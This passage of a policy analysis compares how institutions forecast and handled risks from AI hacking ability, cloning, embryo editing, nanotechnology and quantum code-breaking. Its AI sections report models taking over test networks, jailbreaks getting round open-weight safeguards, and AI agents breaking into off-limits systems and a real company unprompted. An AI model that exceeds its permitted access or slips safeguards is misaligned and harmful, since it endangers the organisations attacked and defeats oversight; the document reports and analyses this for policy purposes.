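AISI had told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network, which nobody was defending, with no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery.

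In May a newer version of Claude Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already become the second model to complete one of the networks. AISI saw this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

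In February, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking ability from eight months to 4.7, according to Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*. At the new rate, ability would grow about sixfold in a year instead of about threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then departed so sharply from earlier trends that reliable forecasting became uncertain, according to The Decoder.

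AISI responded by building harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help in every completed run. The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

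| Reported | Model | Network | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11; an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

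GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in three ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than intended. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the extra access alone was not enough to succeed, if Sol had it too. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because a good security team might notice an intruder and cut it off, though the team would have only five hours to do so.

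Because the safeguards were switched off, the result is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with Astra. It is more useful for judging what could happen once a model this capable is available to download, since users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about Astra four months before AISI published its results. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had "Critical" hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general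 goal.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and allowed the rest to continue. It is debatable whether the framework required a complete halt, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the step as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns* (Paganini, 2026) said it was the first time an AI company had publicly slowed a model's development because of its hacking ability.

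The stricter requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI reported on 18 August that it had not yet moved a significant number of tasks to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three weeks after the announcement, and confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well protected, and had worked out how to exploit them.

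OpenAI also published evidence that its safeguards had improved. When it tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards are meant to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. In another test, based on the attack on Hugging Face, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than an outside evaluation would be. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

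OpenAI had released its first model with "High" hacking ability in February, so it had about six months between the two levels, which was not long enough to get every control ready in advance. However, unlike a government facing hackers, a developer can stop its own work while it catches up.

### Who responded and how quickly

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, it limited access to the model and started Project Glasswing, which let trusted organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of the initiative at more than $100 million. Some sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating pointed out that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of hacking tests, but a second model with similar abilities is also a reason to take the danger more seriously.

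The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint warning on 22 June, 11 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), they described the danger as a concern for an organisation's leaders as well as its technicians.

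Financial authorities also responded mainly with a warning. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, had raised similar concerns by 22 September. The board can recommend measures but cannot order a bank to adopt them.

In August the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, though it reportedly left out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That month, news coverage of Astra on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website also described a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

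The fastest government response came on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results. The NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress changed the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised organisations to reassess those risks, connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. The NCSC had been consulted on AISI's harder networks, which probably helped it respond so quickly. British officials still classify AI as a chronic risk, but two existing bodies, AISI and the NCSC, treated this new result as urgent.

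| Body | First response | Powers used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limited release and Project Glasswing | Its own decision; a new programme | Same day |
| AISI | Published its tests of Mythos Preview | Existing role | About three weeks at most |
| Five Eyes agencies | Joint warning | Existing role | 11 weeks |
| White House | Voluntary reviews of some closed models | New framework without a new law | 17–21 weeks |
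| Financial Stability Board's chair | Warning | Existing role | 24 weeks at most |
| OpenAI | Paused some work on Astra | Existing company rules | One day |
| NCSC | Advice after the Zero Energy results | Existing role | Same day |

OpenAI's time runs from its finding about Astra, and the NCSC's runs from AISI's December results. The others run from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. None of the government responses in the table imposed a binding duty. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers five days before OpenAI's statement, but only because legislators had chosen that date in 2024.

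### How long before anyone can download the same ability

A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor users, block them and improve its safeguards. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model. Defenders therefore have time to prepare between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open-weight one.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7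 months behind on cyber*. The gap has broadly held since July, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new networks.

Anthropic's researchers thought that GLM-5.3 had already made abilities like those of Mythos Preview openly available by September. They reported that simple techniques got around its safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in drawing attention to such weaknesses, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag implies that GLM-5.3 might be slightly weaker than Mythos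 Preview, because counting back that far from mid-September gives a date just before Anthropic announced that model.

If the same gap applies to Astra, which OpenAI released between September and December, a comparable open-weight model would appear between March and July 2027. This is a rough extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that the gap at that time could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the spring's big jumps. Some attackers won't have to wait, because they can buy illegal access to closed models or jailbreak them.

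A comparable open-weight model was expected six to seven months (26 to 30 weeks) after the closed one. The Five Eyes warning came 11 weeks into that period, leaving the organisations that received it 15 to 19 weeks to act. Passing a law would usually take longer than the full six to seven months. Even the EU's Digital Omnibus, which passed quickly, took eight months. By Mosca's rule, a legislature that starts work when a dangerous closed model appears is already too late to deal with the open-weight version.

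Software repairs have a much shorter lead time, but even that may be too long. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A software company can reduce this risk by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

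Old equipment is harder to protect because some of it no longer receives fixes. In June the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, predicted that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. In November the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Replacing old equipment could take a hospital or water company most of those two years or longer.

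### Evidence that institutions coped

Defenders used the months before GLM-5.3 to find and fix software flaws. Fasano and colleagues reported that organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. By the autumn, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

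The pressure increased in October, which became known as "Black October" because a wave of serious flaws became public that month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought reports of strained emergency teams looked like "the system working". The strain does show that people were responding, but it also suggests they had little capacity left for a larger wave.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws companies were finding. Both statements could be true, because the attacks in the November report used old, familiar weaknesses instead of newly discovered ones. The NCSC may also have needed two months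 to recognise the increase, in which case officials could mistake a reporting delay for evidence that defences were holding.

The NCSC linked the rise partly to cheap, capable open models. But it said the attackers' tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't do without them. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Organisations with up-to-date software and good access controls were therefore still much safer than those without.

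### Which part failed

The forecasts were more accurate about the kind of danger than about its speed. The 2024 forecast was that AI would give little help with lateral movement in the period to January 2026, and three months after that period ended, Mythos Preview took over an entire test network. In the 2025 forecast, full automation was unlikely but still had a substantial chance, and tests without defenders do not prove that forecast wrong. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence against it, because AI agents broke into a real company's systems during a test without anyone telling them to attack it. The NCSC has since published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), a new assessment with projections to 2028.

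An earlier date might not have changed much. In 2025 the NCSC was already advising organisations to keep their defences up to date, and in April 2026 AISI repeated the basic advice to install security updates, control access and keep good records. An organisation that followed this advice would have been better protected whether automated attacks came in 2026 or 2028.

The assignment of responsibility mostly worked for closed models. AISI tested them, the NCSC advised the public, and OpenAI had rules that it could apply within a day. The handover from AISI's testers to the NCSC's advisers in December was also quick. Open-weight models exposed a gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though still well behind the best closed American models. CAISI had also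 assessed its successor, GLM-5.3, by 17 September. Such assessments can warn defenders, but anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it whatever the assessment finds.

The clearest failure was a lack of capacity to act, especially among the organisations that own vulnerable systems. Horne blamed flaws that people had "tolerated for far too long", and the NCSC criticised organisations for buying "tech on the cheap". The NCSC can tell a company to replace an unsafe system, but it generally can't force the company to do so or pay for the work. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders, who have to be more careful with AI than attackers do, could not yet use it as freely. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace.

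## Cloning, embryo editing, nanotechnology and quantum computing

Governments have also had to estimate when other technologies would become dangerous, and some of those estimates are now old enough to check. Human cloning seemed impossible until scientists cloned a sheep. Expert bodies judged that embryo editing was not yet ready, but one scientist went ahead. The self-replicating machines that people feared from nanotechnology have not appeared. A quantum computer that can break common encryption doesn't exist yet, but governments have already set dates for replacing that encryption.

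### Human cloning

Many biologists once doubted that anyone could clone an adult mammal. In 1984 James McGrath and Davor Solter concluded in *Science* that cloning mammals by simply transferring a cell's nucleus was biologically impossible. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had fused a cell from an adult sheep with an egg whose nucleus they had removed, and implanted the resulting embryo in another sheep. Human cloning now seemed like it might be only a few years away.

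On 24 February, in *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro*, President Bill Clinton (1997) asked for a report on the legal and ethical issues within ninety days. The commission had 18 members and could only advise. According to a White House summary, it had first met four months earlier and was working on two other subjects when the news broke. It delivered its report on 9 June, after 105 days.

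A week after requesting the report, Clinton banned the use of federal money for cloning human beings. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997) wrote that this prevented "precipitous steps" while it studied the subject. Clinton could act that quickly because he was instructing departments he already controlled, but the ban didn't cover privately funded work.

On the day he received the report, Clinton sent Congress a draft law against cloning a human being. The draft, in the papers of his Domestic Policy Council, required the commission to report again within four and a half years of enactment, describing the state of the science and advising whether to keep the ban. The law would have given a foresight body a fixed role in a legal procedure, which the Office of Technology Assessment had lacked. Congress never passed it, and the commission's charter expired in October 2001.

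Few members of Congress wanted cloned babies, but they disagreed about whether scientists should be free to clone embryos for medical research. The House of Representatives passed bills banning both in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill. In Britain, a court ruled in November 2001 that existing law did not cover cloned embryos. Nineteen days later, Parliament's ban on placing such an embryo in a woman became law, although the argument about research was not settled.

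In January 1998, eleven months after the news about Dolly, the acting commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Michael Friedman, claimed on a radio programme that the agency, which approves new medicines, could already stop human cloning. That October the FDA wrote to the ethics boards that review medical research. According to its *Letter about Human Cloning* (1998), anyone who wanted to clone a person first had to apply to run a clinical trial, and the FDA would not approve an application while safety concerns remained. An article published by the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2004) described this as a ban in effect, but noted that the agency had never formally set out its legal basis.

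In *Does the FDA Have Authority to Regulate Human Cloning?*, the legal scholar Elizabeth Price (1998) noted that the FDA did not specify which provision gave it this authority. The agency later argued that a cloned embryo is a biological product for treating infertility, and also that it is a drug because it affects the body by causing pregnancy, as California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable* describes. Two law professors rejected the agency's position, and one called it "undefendable".

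Congressman Billy Tauzin did not find it "obvious that a human fetus is a drug", as quoted in BioCentury's *Congress considering cloning legislation*. He also pointed out that the FDA's authority covered only safety. If cloning became safe, the agency might have to allow it, whatever people thought of its morality. A ban based only on safety suits a risk that officials expect to be temporary, and it weakens if the technology improves.

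Nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned baby. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 fused eggs, and scientists did not announce monkeys cloned by the same basic method until 2018. The FDA's claim of authority over human cloning may have discouraged some people, but the difficulty of the work and public revulsion probably mattered too. Congress has not passed a ban, and this has done little visible harm so far, but that doesn't show it was wise to go without one.

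### Embryo editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which became widely available after 2012, made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place. If a scientist edits an early embryo, any resulting child can pass the change on to later generations.

In December 2015 scientists, lawyers and ethicists from several countries met in Washington. The organisers' closing statement called it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad social agreement. They gave no date for when this might happen, but wanted regular reviews of their position. In February 2017 a report by the US National Academies also judged the technology not ready and gave no date, but concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions.

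In November 2018, less than three years after the summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The edit was meant to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child from an edited embryo was born later.

The summit and the National Academies had considered when doctors could edit embryos responsibly. An unsafe attempt could come much sooner, because it required only a working tool, a clinic and someone prepared to ignore the advice. For a risk that one person can cause, officials need to know when the least cautious capable person is likely to try. That date is hard to forecast, and officials could not infer it from the judgement that embryo editing was "not ready" for responsible use.

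China had rules against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but no specific crime for breaking them. An older law against illegal medical practice hadn't stopped He Jiankui, but a court used it to convict him thirteen months after the announcement and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The new offence took effect in March 2021, more than two years after the announcement.

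The World Health Organization set up an expert committee in December 2018 and published its recommendations in July 2021. The recommendations included an international register of research and a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe work. The organisation can't force a country to adopt such measures. According to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), He Jiankui has continued gene-editing research since his release, without support from the Chinese government.

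By 2025 companies were also interested in embryo editing. Undark (2026) identifies three startups that wanted to develop it and possibly use it in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Bootstrap Bio ceased operations in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict, and doesn't mention any action by a regulator.

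The journalist Katherine Long told KQED that Preventive, the remaining company, was considering doing its research abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. In the United States, a clause in the annual spending law, first passed in December 2015, stops the FDA from considering applications to edit embryos for pregnancies. Congress has to renew the clause regularly, and it doesn't apply in other countries.

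In May 2025, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after reports of the commercial plans. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argued for waiting at least ten years because there is little medical need, safety is unproven, and ethical and governance questions are unresolved. One safety problem is mosaicism, in which an edit reaches only some of the embryo's cells, so a test on a few cells may give a false picture of the rest.

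*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, June 2026) described new work at Columbia University on base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Knoepfler found the research exciting but still wanted a temporary moratorium because the science was moving so quickly. A moratorium gives officials time to write rules, but if governments wait until 2035 to start writing them, they could be unprepared when the moratorium ends.

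### Nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines the size of molecules that could assemble other objects, including copies of themselves. Drexler warned that such machines might escape and consume the living world, an outcome people came to call "grey goo". In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

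The fear depended partly on how fast replicators could multiply. If a machine and all its descendants copied themselves once an hour, there would be about 17 million machines after a day (2²⁴). But this calculation assumes that someone can build the first machine and that the copies don't run out of energy or materials.

The chemist Richard Smalley thought the first machine was impossible because mechanical fingers would be too thick to place atoms one by one, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers, since enzymes already join molecules precisely without them. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not require free-moving replicators. They concluded that an accidental escape was unlikely if designers avoided building such replicators, and that deliberate misuse was the greater concern.

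In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. In their July 2004 report, they found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating machines were possible, and considered them too remote to need regulation. They gave much more attention to nanoparticles, tiny pieces of ordinary substances that companies were already putting in products such as sunscreen.

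A familiar chemical can behave differently when its particles are very small, partly because they have more surface on which reactions can occur. For spherical particles of diameter d and density ρ, the surface area per gram is

6 ÷ (ρ × d).

Reducing a particle's diameter from one micrometre to ten nanometres increases its surface area per gram a hundredfold. Very small particles may also reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. The report recommended treating chemicals in this form as new substances for safety purposes and avoiding their release into the environment where possible.

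The work thus moved from speculating about machines that posed a distant risk to testing a present one in the laboratory. In 2008 researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation when injected into mice. This was early evidence of a hazard, though it could not show how many people would inhale enough nanotubes to become ill.

The EU was already preparing a suitable law, REACH, which is now its main chemicals law. REACH took effect in 2007 and requires companies to provide safety information on substances they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. It covered nanoparticles, but did not at first specify what companies had to report about them. Those requirements applied from January 2020, more than 15 years after the British report. Even with a general law in place, the EU still needed definitions and test methods, just as it has had to wait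 for technical standards for its AI Act.

The 20-year period Joy gave ended in 2020 without a molecular assembler of the kind he feared. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a risk receding. But nobody proved that such machines are impossible, and a 2006 review by the US National Research Council found that the eventual abilities of molecular manufacturing could not be reliably predicted. The fear lost influence because no working device appeared and because regulators could test nanoparticles instead.

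The British report handled this well. It recommended no rules on replicators, the most dramatic worry about nanotechnology but a weak one, and still took other worries seriously. It also recommended that the government set up a group to look for problems with new technologies early. Such a group would be well placed to notice if molecular assemblers became plausible again.

### Quantum computing

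The threat to encryption has a well-understood mechanism, unlike the grey-goo scenario. The widely used RSA system is secure because it is hard to find two large prime numbers from their product alone. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them efficiently. The computer would need many qubits, the units it calculates with, because qubits make errors and it takes hundreds or thousands of them to store one reliable unit of information.

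*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, says a quantum computer able to break common encryption is possible in the coming decade. SecureWorld's *2030 Clock Is Ticking* reports that before 2026, businesses widely saw the threat as a problem for the mid-2030s.

#### How many qubits an attacker needs

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that breaking a common form of RSA would take 20 million qubits. Comparable estimates from earlier in the decade had ranged from 170 million to one billion. Gidney and Ekerå warned that their figures were rough guides, not exact predictions.

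Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, cut the estimate to under one million qubits and less than a week of computing, with the same assumptions about the hardware. The savings came from approximate arithmetic, denser storage for information not in use, and smaller components for the hardest operations. Gidney's total has three parts:

| Part of the machine | Reliable units | Qubits per unit | Qubits |
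|---|---|---|---|
| Dense storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Storage for units in use | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Space for calculation | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

He rounded the total up to one million in case the dense storage worked less well than expected. Each attempt takes about 12 hours, and an attacker needs about nine attempts on average. With an allowance for errors, that comes to about five days.

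Much of the improvement came from accepting a longer calculation. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 5.9 million for the 2019 design and 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a fall of only a quarter. But the number of qubits matters more to the arrival date, because an attacker who wants one valuable key can wait five days. A government that watched only the growth of quantum computers would have missed the twentyfold fall in the number of qubits required.

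A twentyfold fall in six years equals a halving about every 17 months. Extending that trend would be a mistake because Gidney saw no way to cut the figure by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware.

Other researchers have changed those assumptions. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that a machine that uses individual atoms as qubits could break the same form of RSA with roughly 67,000 to 102,000 of them, depending on how many operations it does at once. The 10,000 in the title is for the smallest machine that could attack ECC-256, another common system. Atomic qubits are about a thousand times slower than those on chips. QuTech's *What do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption* (2026) reports that with 10,000 qubits, breaking one ECC-256 key would take almost three years and breaking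 RSA a century. With 26,000 qubits, the ECC-256 attack would take about ten days.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, October 2026) estimates that breaking RSA would take about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and the estimate assumes that they eliminate it completely. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* puts several recent figures in one series, from tens of millions of qubits down to 10,000. This makes progress look smoother than it is, because the later designs use different machines and some take far longer to run. The fairest comparison is the fall from 20 million qubits to one million.

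#### How the deadlines moved

Replacing the encryption takes so long that governments had to begin without knowing reliably when quantum computers would be able to break it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a ten-year process to choose new methods that should resist quantum computers, and published the first three standards in August 2024. Organisations then have to find everywhere they use the old encryption, buy or write replacements, and test them.

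In May 2022 the US government aimed to remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. The June 2026 OMB memo sets almost the same goal for the end of 2030. Agencies therefore had over 13 years when the government set the first target and four and a half when it set the second. Other bodies have also set or recommended dates:

| Set in | Body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | NIST, draft | Discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035 |
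| June 2025 | European Union | High-risk uses in critical infrastructure by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses by the end of 2035 |
| March 2026 | Google | 2029 |
| June 2026 | White House | The most important federal systems by the end of 2030 for agreeing secret keys and 2031 for digital signatures |

*Quantum Security Deadlines are Here* (The Quantum Insider) gives the EU dates, and *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) gives Google's. OMB still allows federal agencies until 2035 for their remaining systems. In October, *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) counted milestones in 24 jurisdictions and found that regulators kept setting earlier dates.

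The new deadlines don't mean that officials expect a code-breaking machine by 2030. Gidney doesn't expect one by then, but he supports NIST's dates because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." This is a sensible way to use an uncertain forecast. By Mosca's inequality, some long-lived secrets needed protection years ago even if the machine arrives late.

The government's power to enforce the dates varies. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) directs federal agencies to move, but makes the work subject to available funding. It also gives officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring certain government contractors to comply by the end of 2030. For private operators of critical infrastructure, the order offers only help with planning.

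#### The disclosures of December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Both standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Sabin reports that independent cryptographers judged the method much more demanding than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic wrote that the result had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice.

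Two days later, US security agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The National Security Agency (NSA) still told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The NSA did not name the affected methods, and it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's published research.

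Experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic also denied any immediate threat to the public, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). Britain's NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable.

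Responsibilities were less clear than the technical advice. NIST is in charge of civilian encryption standards, but it published only one short statement, late on 3 December, with no technical details. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considered the NSA the most useful source, although many cryptographers distrust it. People who knew the details had reportedly agreed to keep them secret. Secrecy can give organisations time to repair a weakness, but it also prevents them from judging which systems to repair first.

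The disclosures also exposed a limit of the forecasts. For years officials had estimated how long current encryption would stay secure mainly from progress in quantum computing. But AI research could weaken that encryption in another way, or weaken its replacement before organisations have finished installing it, and counting qubits would not reveal either development.

NIST had allowed for some surprises of this kind. One of its first three standards, for digital signatures, doesn't depend on lattices. OMB's memo also tells agencies to build systems that let them change encryption methods without replacing everything else. It permits hybrid designs, where an attacker must break both an old method and a new one, though it warns that these add complexity. Collingridge recommended similar flexibility for technologies whose faults nobody can foresee.

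### How the four cases compare

| | Human cloning | Embryo editing | Nanotechnology | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected date | Impossible, then perhaps within years | None given; "not ready" | Assemblers by about 2020 | Often the mid-2030s |
| What happened | No confirmed cloned baby | Edited twins by November 2018 | No assemblers; questions about nanoparticles instead | No code-breaking machine known |
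| Enforcement power | FDA claim with a disputed legal basis | Weak rules in China until 2021; moratorium calls not binding | EU chemicals law | Strong for US agencies, weaker for private firms |
| Time taken | 105 days for advice; 11 months for the FDA's claim; no federal ban | 13 months to a conviction; 32 months to WHO recommendations | 13 months for a report; over 15 years to specific EU rules | 10 years for standards; up to 11 more for replacement |
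| Agreement about the threat | Broad on babies, poor on research | Broad that it was too early | Poor on assemblers, better on testing particles | Broad on the mechanism, poor on the date |

Advice took months in the first three cases. Detailed technical rules took much longer, even when governments agreed they needed them. Emergency legislation could be very quick if it was narrow, as Britain's cloning ban shows. The American bills covered a disputed question as well as an agreed one, and Congress enacted neither part.

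Agreement that a technology was dangerous didn't always bring it under control. Legal power matters most when someone is determined to go ahead. Most experts thought embryo editing was premature in 2018, but that did not stop He Jiankui. The FDA's position on cloning had a doubtful legal basis but seems to have met little resistance. According to California Healthline, some of the people the agency would regulate supported its position.

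These cases can't show how often sorting risks by how soon they are expected fails. They are famous partly because something surprising happened or because people had feared something dramatic. A risk is less likely to attract attention if officials predicted its timing correctly and handled it quietly, or if they dismissed it and it never came. To measure a failure rate, researchers would have to follow every risk whose timing a government estimated in a given year.

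#### Where they resemble AI

Cloning is the closest precedent for a sudden change in what people think possible. AI has produced similar surprises, and governments have again responded first with advice and existing powers. But Dolly's success was hard to repeat, and a human clone would need donated eggs, a willing mother and nine months of pregnancy. AI abilities can become reliable much faster, as AISI's hacking tests showed between April and December 2026. Companies can also run many copies of a successful model at once. The decades without a cloned baby are therefore poor evidence that AI regulators can safely wait.

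Embryo editing shows that a consensus among careful experts reveals little about what the least careful person will do. The same problem arises with open-weight AI models, because one user can remove the safeguards that most others leave in place. In both fields, companies that can work in several countries are also hard to regulate, as Preventive's interest in the Emirates illustrates. However, He Jiankui needed patients and a clinic, and the Chinese authorities could find and stop him. His experiment directly affected three children, whereas an AI system can affect far more people before anyone identifies who is responsible.

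Sceptics of AI catastrophe can reasonably cite nanotechnology, where a frightening risk was given a date and did not arrive. That example justifies asking for evidence of a mechanism, but it is a weaker guide to what will happen with AI. In 2004 no molecular assembler existed, so researchers had no early version to test. AI researchers can measure abilities in working models, and those models have already broken out of a test environment and attacked a company. This does not prove that a catastrophe will follow, but it gives officials more evidence to examine than the Royal Society had.

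The nanotechnology case also shows that regulators can turn from a distant risk to a present one without anyone having disproved the distant one. That was reasonable in 2004 because the distant risk had little support. For AI, the same models can pose both kinds of risk, so moving all the staff to present harms would leave nobody to examine evidence about later ones.

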